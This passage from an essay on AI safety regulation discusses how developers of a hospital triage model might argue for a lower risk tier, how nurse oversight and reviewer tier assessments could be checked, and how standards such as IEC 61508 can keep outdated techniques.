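Since tier 1 is so much cheaper, developers have a strong reason to argue that their product belongs there. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) describes three legitimate ways to lower a tier in the car industry: splitting an ASIL D function between two independent ASIL B components, letting a person intervene, and restricting where the vehicle drives. Each can reduce the risk, but only if it works in practice.

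A triage developer might claim tier 2 because a nurse sees every patient within 15 minutes. If the hospital's records show two-hour waits on winter nights, a patient given a low score could die waiting, and the product belongs in tier 3. Tier 2 approval therefore ends if waiting times exceed the limit.

Tier 1 depends on nurses judging for themselves. A tired nurse may not notice that the model is wrong, so Braband and Schäbe are too generous in saying that a system normally needs no SIL if a person can always override it. The hospital could check that nurses record their ratings before opening the score. It could also show them some deliberately wrong scores in a training exercise and count how many they question.

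*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers assess how critical a system is themselves and compare their assessment with the developer's. For triage, the higher of the two tiers could apply until the reviewers and developer agree. A regulator could also assign the tier itself, which would take far less time than reviewing every product in full.

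### Techniques that become outdated

A required technique can stay in a standard long after engineers have found something better. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for example, is still current. Putting the AI requirements in TS 22440 may help, because a committee could revise them without reopening the whole standard.

The triage regime reduces the problem of outdated techniques by making outcomes mandatory and most techniques advisory. For example, the developer must show how many emergencies the system misses, but may replace the recommended age-group tests if it has a better way to find weak spots. Assessors then have to judge whether the replacement is better, which takes more of their time and makes the shortage of assessors worse.

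Feakins and colleagues oppose turning safety case arguments into rigid standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system and its context. But fixed tests are quick to check and make it easier to compare one release with the next. The triage regime could keep its fixed tests and require hospitals to replace the oldest test cases every year, so that they continue to resemble current patients.
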